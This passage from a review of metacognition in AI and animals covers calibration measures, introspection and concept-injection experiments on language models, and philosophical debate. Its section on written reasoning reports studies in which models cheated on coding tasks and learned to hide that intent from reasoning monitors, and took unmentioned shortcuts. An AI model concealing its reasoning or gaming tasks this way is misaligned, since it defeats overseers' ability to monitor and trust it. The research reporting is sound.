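In principle, an agent could use the value of computation to make every decision in metacognitive control. Checking an answer, asking for help and searching for the cause of a failure all use resources and may lead to a better action, so the agent can compare them on one scale. The Metacognitive Loop already does something similar when it chooses the repair with the highest expected utility.

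However, it can make that choice only because its designers listed the possible failures and repairs in advance. The theory ranks the computations available to an agent but does not supply them. In the petrol story, the theory could help Meta-AQUA decide whether to keep looking for the cause of its failure, but it could not provide the failure pattern that identifies the cause.

The theory also depends on estimates that may be wrong. In the first example, B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. If the agent mistakenly gives the 8 only a 1% chance, it will value the computation at 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 instead of 1.5, and will skip it if it costs more than 0.03. Its false belief then leads it to avoid the one computation that would correct that belief. An agent that is confidently wrong therefore needs some other warning, such as an event that contradicts its expectations.

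Good estimates usually come from experience. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their rule assumes enough past experience with exactly the same problem. Lieder and Griffiths's model requires less, because people can apply what they have learned to similar problems. But experience can mislead when conditions change, which is when an agent most needs to adapt and has the least relevant experience.

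Another gap concerns benefits that come later. When the refrigerator robot reviewed its work, the review helped with every similar task afterwards but not with the one it had just finished. To value such a review, an agent has to predict which tasks it will face. Hay and colleagues had a small version of this problem in Go, where a simulation run for one move can also help with later moves. They wrote that including this benefit would require a substantial extension of the theory, and used a fixed threshold instead.

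SOFAI has a partial remedy for poor estimates. Between tasks, it solves some recent problems again using only the slow solver, compares the results with what it originally did, and adjusts how readily it uses that solver. In the second set of grid experiments, this improved the average reward in about three quarters of the comparisons, usually by a small amount and with more computing time. The method works only if the slow solver is a good standard for comparison. If both solvers share a false assumption, solving the problem again will seem to confirm the mistake.

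## Metacognition that neural networks learn

De Sabbata and colleagues trained a language model to reason longer about hard questions than easy ones, without giving it a component for judging difficulty. Researchers who see metacognition as a learned ability expect training to produce other kinds of monitoring in the same way. If training penalises made-up answers, for example, an internal signal that separates knowledge from guesses would help the network avoid the penalty, so training may strengthen that signal.

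The drawback is that nobody knows in advance where the monitoring happens. An engineer can read MIDCA's trace, but researchers have to infer a neural network's monitoring from its answers or from its *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. They also have to check that a model which seems to report on itself isn't just using clues that anyone could see. Most of their experiments test whether models monitor themselves, which is a separate question from whether they act on what they monitor.

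### Calibration and sensitivity

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, 70% are correct. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence, then averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and assigns 90% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no hint of which ten answers are wrong. Another model might assign 60% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one. That model is badly calibrated, but an engineer could fix it by replacing 60% with 100% and 50% with 0%. Replacing values wouldn't help the first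 model, because its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

Psychologists call the ability to tell one's own right answers from one's wrong ones *metacognitive sensitivity*, or *type 2 discrimination*. The type 1 task is to answer a question, such as whether a statement is true, and the type 2 task is to judge whether that answer is right. One measure of type 2 discrimination, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a model whose confidence is always 90%, and 1 for a model whose confidence is 60% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong.

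The AUROC also depends on how good a model is at the task. Strong evidence tends to make an answer both right and confident, so a more skilled model may get a higher score without being any better at monitoring itself. Signal detection theory, a statistical theory of how observers tell signals from noise, offers a correction. It first measures skill with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"). For a model that judges whether statements are true,

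d′ = z(share of true statements it calls true) − z(share of false statements it calls true)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the model calls 84% of true statements and 16% of false statements true, the two z values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0.

Researchers then measure how often the model is confident when it is right and when it is wrong. They calculate the d′ that would produce the same pattern in an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind its answers. This value is called *meta-d′*. If it is 1.2, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ (the *M-ratio*) is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6, so the model's confidence has lost some of the information that its answers used. A ratio of 1 means no loss. A ratio above 1 means that the confidence uses extra information, as when someone realises just after answering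 that they pressed the wrong button.

In a study that Liu and colleagues describe, Cacioli found that two measures, the AUROC and the M-ratio, ranked models in exactly opposite orders. The M-ratio usually requires a choice between fixed options, so it is hard to apply to open-ended answers.

### How well models judge their own answers

Researchers can prompt a model to state its confidence or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Liu and colleagues report results for both. Wang and colleagues calculated confidence from probabilities in open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and found M-ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05. Dai prompted models, including GPT-5.2, to state their confidence and found M-ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92.

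The models and questions differed, so the gap doesn't prove that information is lost when a model states its confidence as a number, but the way models use the scale suggests that some is. When Dai asked for confidence from 0 to 100, more than 75% of the responses fell on just three values, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave better M-ratios. The ratios computed from the models' probabilities were higher, but the experimenter reads those probabilities, not the model, and they also determine the answer, so a ratio near 1 is unsurprising.

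Models also seem to learn little from their record. Cash and colleagues found that models were largely overconfident and, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how they had done. Barkan and colleagues found that leading models could predict better than chance whether they would succeed at a task, but that their predictions did not improve with familiarity and that reasoning models predicted no better than others. Long reasoning may even make self-assessment less accurate. Sha and colleagues found this effect even though long reasoning improved performance, but they tested only tasks that involve manipulating digits.

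### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might judge its answers well because it can recognise hard questions. To test for self-knowledge beyond this, researchers compare a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. Binder and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generations to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, then trained other models on the same record of behaviour to make the same predictions. The first models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did.

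*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the idea behind such comparisons the *privileged access hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a model can use information about its own computation that an outsider could not reliably recover from its behaviour. Binder's result supports the hypothesis, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that a model could also predict its behaviour by simulating its answer to the hypothetical question. This would use the model's own computation without representing anything about that computation.

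In other cases, a model's apparent self-knowledge is no more accurate than an outsider's estimate from the same information. A language model's *temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), Song and colleagues found that the estimate followed the style of the sentence. Models told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, and those told to write a "factual" one generally reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting. A different model that read the same text estimated the temperature just as well.

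Training can give models more specific self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models could then report those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, no one could have guessed them from the question. However, the models may have been recalling facts about themselves stored during training, much as a person remembers being bad with names, rather than observing their decisions as they made them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) concludes that accurate reports alone often cannot establish introspection, and that researchers also need evidence about how the model produces those reports.

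### Steering activations with feedback

In neurofeedback, people see a score calculated from their brain activity and try to change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, 2025) adapted the method to language models. The models saw sentences with labels that depended on their own activations. They then had to label new sentences or produce activations that matched a given label. They could do both to some extent, but only for a small part of the possible activation patterns. Ji-An calls this part a "metacognitive space".

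This design is weak because a model can often work out the labels from the sentences. If one label goes with kind actions and another with cruel ones, the model only has to recognise kindness. *Can LLMs Introspect?* tested this explanation on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. When the labels came from an arbitrary pattern of activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the most common label. For another set of labels, a simple classifier given only the words, without the model's later activations, matched or beat the models.

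Aoki and colleagues removed the clues by making the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model saw a score and tried to raise it without knowing what it measured. For a neutral sentence, the score might depend on how positive the model's activations were. A model that could steer its activations should have made them more positive when positivity raised the score and less positive when positivity lowered it. Instead, the activations tended to become more positive under both rules, and even when the scores were random. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models showed small effects in some settings but no reliable control.

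Newer models have done slightly better. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) first let models write their own sentences to raise or lower a score based on their activations. Gemma 4 31B moved its score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, on a scale where 100 points covers nearly the whole normal range. But the models moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so they had apparently learned which sentences worked and had no special access to themselves.

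Baldelli and colleagues then held the sentence constant, and three of ten models still moved their scores in the requested direction. The gap between the scores when models tried to raise them and when they tried to lower them was largest for Qwen3.5-27B, at 1.8 points. Qwen3.6-27B had a gap of 1.1 points, and Gemma 4 31B had one of only 0.4. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. Because the models could not have done this by choosing words, it is the best evidence of control from this kind of test, but the effect is very small. The researchers also can't rule out that the random scores they used for comparison affected the models differently under the two instructions.

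Models have much more control when the instruction names the target. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) told 25 open models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as bread. Every model could strengthen its internal representation of the concept, and nearly all could adjust the strength on a scale from 1 to 4. Telling a model not to think about bread usually brought the representation down to its level without any instruction.

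Kowalski and colleagues combined six measures of control into a score from 0 to 1. The models scored between 0.059 and 0.538, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did best. Newer models in the same family usually scored lower, so this ability does not simply grow as models improve. The ability may also not require monitoring, because a model can respond to the word "bread" in an instruction without checking what its activations represent. Aoki's models, by contrast, had to discover what to change using only the score they received.

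### Detecting an injected concept

Another way to test self-knowledge is to create an internal state and ask the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude models. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

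At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A report counted as a success only if the model detected the injection before writing the concept's name, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. This influence must be internal, rather than pass through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own. A model with a strong impulse to say "bread" might answer "I am thinking about bread" without recognising the impulse. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model detected anything, because an impulse to say "bread" would not by itself produce the answer "yes".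 He considers the results only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into its activations from before the reply, it tended to accept the word as intended. This suggests that Claude used its earlier internal state as well as the text to judge, which would help an agent distinguish its own decisions from words that someone else had put in its history.

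### What the models detect

An injected pattern makes a model's processing unusual, so a model might report an injection whenever anything seems odd. *Can LLMs Introspect?* tested this by adding trials without an injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a subject. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, whose results had resembled Claude's, often reported injections in these trials too. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

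This is strong evidence that these models can't tell where a disturbance came from, but weaker evidence that they have no information about their own states, since telling a model that it is obsessed with a subject also changes its activations. The sceptics accept this distinction. They argue that passing Lindsey's test does not establish introspection, because a simple rule that reports an injection whenever some number gets too large would also pass.

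Models are also poor at identifying what a disturbance contains. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, but neither correctly named the concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words unrelated to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Detection alone could prompt an agent to check its work, but would not indicate what to repair.

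The injections also produced false claims. At one layer and strength where Qwen detected injections well, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate for the real question, so Lederman and Mahowald still think some of the detection is genuine. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, which suggests a bias towards "yes".

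Supporters reply with evidence about the mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of internal features. One group promotes the default answer "no". The other responds to many kinds of injected pattern and suppresses the first group, which lets the model answer "yes". For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both the difference between the two patterns and its exact opposite. If one of these had only pushed the model towards "yes", the other should have pushed it towards "no". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also identifies components that affect whether a model reports an injection and which position in the text it points to.

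Some models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had detected injected concepts, although it usually denied any injection. After the model read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. Its answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as evidence that the model detects more than the mere presence of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes it more likely to appear in the answer whether or not the model recognises it.

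The largest negative result comes from Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). Ferrara altered internal parts of open models and compared the models' reports with those from sham trials, in which nothing had changed. Across 78,000 measurements, the AUROC was about 0.5007, almost exactly chance, although the models contained the information needed to answer correctly. Some alterations were to small components and may be harder to detect than a strong pattern for a whole concept. Even so, the result suggests that detection depends heavily on the kind of disturbance.

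Lindsey told VentureBeat that his experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because Claude had never encountered the task in training. He also warned against believing everything a model says about itself. None of these injection experiments used the strongest closed models of late 2026, so they do not settle what those models can do.

### What post-training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a *base model*. They then use *post-training* to turn it into an assistant. Post-training seems essential for detecting injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. The assistant version had no false positives.

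The kind of post-training matters too. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate example answers. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. The researchers took a version of OLMo 3.1 32B whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning and trained it further in several ways. The table gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points.

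| Further training | Detection minus false positives |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Imitating the rejected answers | −16.2 |

DPO produced the ability to detect injections even though its training pairs did not teach it. This supports the view that metacognition can arise without anyone designing it, although a lower false positive rate may be partly due to the model learning to answer "no" more often.

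Post-training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma 3 27B, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn during post-training to deny having thoughts, and so deny injections they have detected. But a model trained to report more may learn to produce the right words without using the state they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses this risk with a task that lets researchers check whether a trained report depends on the internal signal. It does not settle whether models have privileged access before such training.

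Control of activations develops earlier. In two OLMo models that Kowalski and colleagues followed through training, control scores were between 0.09 and 0.23 early on and reached about 0.38 in the base models. Post-training raised them only slightly, to 0.42 and 0.40.

Post-training may make a model's confidence less reliable. Liu and colleagues link overconfidence to training on human ratings, among other causes. When Cacioli compared base and assistant versions of Llama 3, d′ and meta-d′ were nearly the same, but the assistant's M-ratio was slightly lower, especially on science questions. Developers can also train models to monitor themselves better. Liu and colleagues report that models expressed their uncertainty more faithfully when training also rewarded them for distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

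### Written reasoning as a record

Meta-AQUA's trace records the steps the program carried out, but a reasoning model's written steps are not guaranteed to describe the computation inside the network. The text still affects the answer, because the model uses its earlier words to generate the next ones. The text can therefore hold useful intermediate results, but it can also leave out what decided the answer.

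Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by putting hints to the answer in questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models can also misreport simple facts about their written reasoning. According to Liu and colleagues, Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 could not detect how long its own reasoning was.

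The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues make a more basic objection in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). They argue that a model's intermediate text resembles human thinking because models learn to produce text of that kind, and that the resemblance is not evidence that the text works like thinking. An "aha" in the middle of a solution need not mark a discovery. The group trained small models to solve mazes using records of a search procedure. Models trained on mazes paired with records from other mazes did about as well as models trained on the correct pairs, and sometimes better.

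So intermediate text can improve answers even when its content is wrong for the problem, which means that better answers are not evidence that the text is accurate. However, the experiment used small models and formal records, so it doesn't show that the content matters as little when a large model reasons in ordinary language.

Some of a model's internal reasoning never reaches the text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models for internal representations that make a model more likely to say a particular word later. A small, changing set of these representations also seems to carry the model's silent reasoning. For example, a model reading code might represent that there is a bug without mentioning it. When the researchers suppressed the set, the model still wrote fluently but struggled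 with complex internal reasoning. The model could not report the rest of its processing, which is much larger. These results support the idea that models learn limited access to their own states, but they also mean that even an honest report would cover only a small part of the computation.

Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and what it does. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was penalised when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and still cheated at a significant rate. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a similar effect in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.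 The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have seen an improvement, even though the model had not necessarily taken fewer shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

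## Does metacognition require a model of oneself?

Lindsey's fourth condition for introspection was that a model must represent a state as its own. A model that merely detects something unusual in its activations would fail that condition, even if the signal is useful. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether this simpler kind of monitoring is metacognition. The disagreement matters for artificial agents too, because a condition strict enough to exclude monkeys would probably also exclude most programs.

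The dispute is about what information a system can access about itself and how it uses that information, not about felt experience. Nolte and colleagues take this distinction from the philosopher Ned Block and illustrate it with spicy food. A system can represent that the food is spicy and plan to add yoghurt, whether or not it experiences any taste. In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish having a self-model from having subjective self-awareness, which they consider difficult or impossible to prove in a machine.

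### Four rival conditions

Nolte and colleagues adapt their condition from work by Sanz and colleagues. A system is cognitive if it uses models of other systems when it interacts with them. It is also metacognitive if it uses a model of itself when it acts on itself, for example to change how it is reasoning. The "self" is the mind or program without its body, so using a model of its own arm to reach for a cup does not make a robot metacognitive. The self-model can be anything from a graph of the program's components to statistics about its behaviour.

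In O'Neill's (2025) more demanding version, an agent uses its self-model to work out what would happen in other circumstances. Someone who is unsure whether they saw a faint light might ask, "Would I have seen it if it hadn't been there?" A table of past success rates could count as a self-model for Nolte and colleagues, but an agent couldn't use it to answer that question.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers sets a different condition, *metarepresentation*, which means representing one's own mental states as mental states ("I believe that p"). His *Two Concepts of Metacognition* separates metarepresentational processes from *executive* ones, which direct attention and manage working memory. He writes that research on people usually concerns the metarepresentational kind. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), Carruthers also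 proposes that people work out what they themselves believe or want with the same "mindreading" faculty that they use on others, by interpreting evidence such as their behaviour and inner speech. One could accept that metacognition requires metarepresentation and still reject this theory of where self-knowledge comes from.

*From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) defines metacognition as the abilities to monitor and control one's own cognitive activity, meaning activity that aims at information, such as remembering. *Procedural* metacognition does this without concepts of mental states. It uses cues about how the processing is going, such as how long an answer takes to come to mind or how many alternatives compete with it. These cues produce feelings of ease or uncertainty, which guide the decision to continue or stop. Proust holds that the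 feelings are conscious, so her account, taken literally, excludes any machine that feels nothing. The nearest equivalent in a machine is an internal signal that the agent can act on or disregard.

The last condition comes from neuroscience. *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) divides consciousness into two kinds of computation. In the first, C1, information becomes available to the whole system for report, memory and action. In the second, C2 or self-monitoring, the system monitors its own processing and obtains information about itself. Either can occur without the other. People can report a decision but misjudge whether it was right (C1 without C2), and they can monitor themselves in ways they can't report (C2 without C1).

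Nolte and colleagues consider their account very close to C2, but C2 includes knowing the position of one's body, which they exclude. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) give a later, stricter version of C2, in which the system must maintain a model of its own capacity and be able to report to itself, even silently, what it knows and where it has made errors.

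### The argument for metarepresentation

The case for the strict condition has three premises:

1. Metacognition is cognition about cognition.
2. A state is about a cognitive process only if it represents that process as cognitive.
3. Representing a process as cognitive requires concepts of mental states, such as knowing or remembering.

If all three are true, an animal or program without such concepts cannot have metacognition.

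Proust objects to starting from "cognition about cognition", because the definition then settles a question that experiments should decide. The Greek prefix gives that definition little support, since "meta" meant such things as "after" and "above" but not "about". The research behind the term also began with the more modest idea of monitoring memory, as Flavell coined "metamemory" for findings that the psychologist Joseph Hart had described in 1965 as "memory monitoring".

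Experiments by Asher Koriat and colleagues count against the premise that a state must represent a process as cognitive to be about it. When people judge whether they will remember something, they rely largely on how easily they process it. That ease carries information about their memory and affects what they do next, even if they never think "this is a memory". A defender of the premise could reply that carrying information is not the same as representing, since tree rings carry information about a tree's age without representing it. This reply is weaker for a system that, unlike a tree, uses the information to regulate the process it came from.

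Some programs challenge the premise about concepts. Meta-AQUA, for example, can mark a node in its trace as a memory it failed to retrieve, and choose a repair accordingly. It therefore represents a mental event as a particular kind of mental event using only a small set of labels, though it is debatable whether those labels amount to concepts. It also uses one algorithm for both story characters and itself, which resembles Carruthers's single faculty. But Meta-AQUA reads a record of its own steps, whereas Carruthers thinks people have to infer their thoughts from indirect evidence. So even if he is right about people, designers can give a machine more direct access to its own processing.

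There is some evidence that people interpret themselves. Dehaene and Naccache cite research on choice blindness, in which people give reasons for a choice they did not make, and compare this with a language model that was asked how it had added two numbers and described a method that had little to do with the one it used. Such mistakes show that self-knowledge is sometimes an interpretation, but not that it always is.

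### What animals do when they are unsure

The main argument against requiring metarepresentation is that some animals and very young children regulate their own thinking, although they seem to have no concepts of mental states. Much of the evidence comes from tests in which they can decline a question or bet on their answer.

Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and later tested whether they could recognise it. On some trials, they could decline the test and take a less preferred food. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that after longer delays the monkeys remembered less and declined more tests, but stayed accurate on the tests they chose to take. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* adds that they also tended to decline when they had seen no picture.

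Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys bet on answers they had already given. A monkey saw six pictures, tried to pick out one of them from a set of nine, and then touched one of two icons. The high-confidence icon gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the low-confidence icon always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

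Sceptics suspect that such animals are only reacting to the difficulty of the task. A monkey could learn that long delays usually end in failure, and decline whenever the delay is long. It might also choose the escape option because none of the pictures attracts it strongly. Hampton therefore proposed in 2009 that a metacognitive response must improve the animal's results and must not depend on competition between the options it sees, cues in its surroundings, or its own behaviour, such as hesitation.

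Few experiments exclude all of these explanations. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five pictures one after another and asked which of two had come first. When the two had been close together in the list, the monkeys were less accurate and more likely to avoid the test. The pictures did not show how close they had been, so the monkeys presumably relied on memory. But they chose whether to take the test while looking at it, so competition between the options could still explain some of the avoidance. The bets avoid this problem because they came after the answer.

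Monkeys also seek information without laboratory training. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* reports that wild monkeys adapted their search for hidden food to what they knew, although they sometimes looked when they already remembered where it was. Some looked less when looking took more effort, and others looked more when the food was better, but only one did both.

An experiment with rats separates confidence from difficulty more clearly. As Proust describes it, Kepecs and Mainen had rats identify the main component of a mixture of smells, then either wait several seconds for a reward or give up and start again. Rats chose correctly on some trials and incorrectly on others with the same mixture, and they behaved more confidently when they were right. The activity of about a fifth of the neurons in one part of the frontal cortex predicted whether the choice was right, and did not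 follow expected reward.

Goupil and Kouider tested infants aged 12 and 18 months in a similar way. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, and after a delay the infant pointed to a box and searched it. The toy was in a pocket that the infant couldn't reach, so the researchers could measure how long the infant kept searching. This depended on both the delay and whether the infant had chosen the right box. Proust argues that if the strength of the memory alone controlled the search, only the delay would matter. That argument assumes that memories of the same age are equally strong. If a memory is stronger on one trial, it could cause both the right choice and the longer search. The rat results allow a similar explanation, because a rat's perception of the same smell can vary randomly between trials.

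### Acting on a memory or monitoring it

Carruthers explains the monkeys' behavior in this way. In his account, a monkey can follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is the content of an image in its memory. If no image comes to mind, it declines the test. When a monkey can't tell which category a pattern belongs to, it imagines pressing a key, judges that this is unlikely to succeed and feels bad about that option. Neither case requires the monkey to think about its own mind.

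Proust replies that animals weigh uncertainty and reward separately. In an experiment by Zakrzewski and colleagues, monkeys collected tokens for right answers and lost them all after a mistake. Before answering, they could cash in their tokens, but this meant a time-out, and they still had to answer the question. They often cashed in when uncertain, so they were not simply avoiding unpleasant questions. Still, a monkey that imagined a mistake might feel worse about it when it had more tokens to lose, so Carruthers could explain this result too.

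Carruthers proposes testing people who have difficulty thinking about mental states, including some people with autism or schizophrenia. He predicts that they will decline hard questions at the right times but report their uncertainty poorly. Proust's theory makes the same prediction, so the test would not distinguish between the two theories. She cites a similar result in children aged about three and a half. The children's explicit confidence ratings were no higher for things they had remembered than for things they had not. But when they had remembered correctly, they looked longer at the smiley faces that stood for high confidence.

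A better test is whether the signal varies with the quality of the animal's own processing or only with the reward it expects. The evidence from rat neurons supports Proust on this point. She reports that Carruthers now accepts that animals find information rewarding in itself, and she considers much of their remaining disagreement terminological.

These animals and children may also have concepts of mental states, since failing a verbal test of what others believe does not prove that they lack them. Bernard and colleagues found that three-year-olds' skill at declining questions was unrelated to their performance on such tests. This makes it less likely that the skill and test performance depend on the same ability, but it does not show that the children had no relevant concepts.

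Carruthers also objects that this use of "metacognition" trivialises the word, because the systems that control movement and combine the senses predict and correct their own errors too. Proust answers that metacognition regulates activities that aim at information, and that the individual can decide whether to act on a metacognitive feeling. Automatic corrections to movement or perception usually lack one or both of these features.

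### Six test cases

The table applies the four conditions to six systems. The C2 column uses the 2017 definition, and the procedural column replaces conscious feelings with an internal signal that the system can use flexibly. The verdicts follow from the definitions, whose proposers have not judged most of these cases themselves.

| System | Self-model | Metarepresentation | Procedural metacognition | C2 |
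|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Calibrated classifier | Only if it acts on its confidence | No | Only if it acts on its confidence | Partly |
| External log analyser | No | No | No | No |
| Soar impasse | Yes | Not without further knowledge | Arguably | Yes |
| Learned stopping rule | Only if it uses the system's own state | No | Only if it uses the system's own state | Only if it uses the system's own state |
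| Language model that writes "wait, that is wrong" | Depends on the cause | Only if it represents a mistaken belief as its own | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause |

A thermostat regulates room temperature but has no information about any reasoning of its own. A calibrated classifier might label a picture "cat" with 80% confidence. That number helps a user decide whether to trust the label, but the classifier doesn't use it. If a designer adds a rule that sends uncertain pictures to a slower method, the whole system has both monitoring and control.

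Nolte and colleagues exclude most external log analysers, which find faults in another program, because they are outside the system and do not regulate it. If an engineer lets an analyser restart failed components, the combined system can meet the self-model condition, even though the analysis is unchanged. Putting a monitor inside the system is not enough either. Li and colleagues describe a self-driving vehicle in which one part supervises the others and reports errors but cannot change what they do.

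A Soar impasse records what kind of knowledge is missing, and the agent's rules use this record to choose what to reason about next. The record does not automatically represent the missing knowledge as "I don't know".

A learned stopping rule raises the same difficulty as the animal experiments. A language model that has learned to reason briefly about easy questions may be using its own progress to decide when to stop, or it may only recognise the kind of question that was easy in training. Questions that look easy but are hard for that model could separate the two explanations, because a rule that depends on appearance would stop too early on them.

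A language model's "wait, that is wrong" could also have several causes. People sometimes realise they have made a mistake just after answering, before anyone tells them. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that the brain may continue to gather evidence after it has decided. A language model might likewise continue working on a problem after answering and detect a conflict with its answer. But it might instead write "wait" because similar text in its training often continued that way, or because it reread its answer as it would read anyone else's.

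Under Carruthers's theory, people learn about their own thoughts by interpreting them, so rereading would not necessarily disqualify the model. To qualify, the model would have to interpret the sentence as evidence of its own mistaken belief. "That is wrong" refers only to the answer, so the words alone do not show that the model has made this interpretation.

Dehaene and Naccache see "preliminary signatures" of C2, or self-monitoring, in the internal representations of Anthropic's Claude. During some tasks, Claude's representations included reflections on its own honesty and signs that it had detected a test of its ethics. The base model already had a workspace of shared information but did not seem to monitor itself, so post-training apparently added the self-monitoring. Some of their other examples are weaker evidence for C2. For instance, when Claude read invented search results, it represented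 the idea "fake", which is a judgement about the results, not about itself.

### Objections from the Tokyo meeting

In an abstract for *研究集会「AIとメタ認知」* (2026), a meeting on AI and metacognition held in Tokyo in October, Kodai Sato and Koji Ota argue that current AI lacks the self-concept that supports advanced metacognition. A system may correct its output without understanding the output as its own or reasoning from long-term knowledge about itself. Requiring a self-concept is stricter than requiring the self-model in Nolte and colleagues' definition, which can be a set of statistics.

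Katsunori Miyahara objects to treating metacognition as something that happens inside an individual. He draws on enactivism, the view that thinking arises from an organism's engagement with its surroundings. People understand, justify and control their decisions partly through their bodies and their relations with others, so he doubts that an internal monitor will automatically make AI easier to explain. The refrigerator robot partly supports his point, since it reviewed its work only after an instructor commented. But the objection is weaker against monitors that only correct errors. The counter that interrupted Jev helped it finish its tasks, even though the counter had no social understanding.

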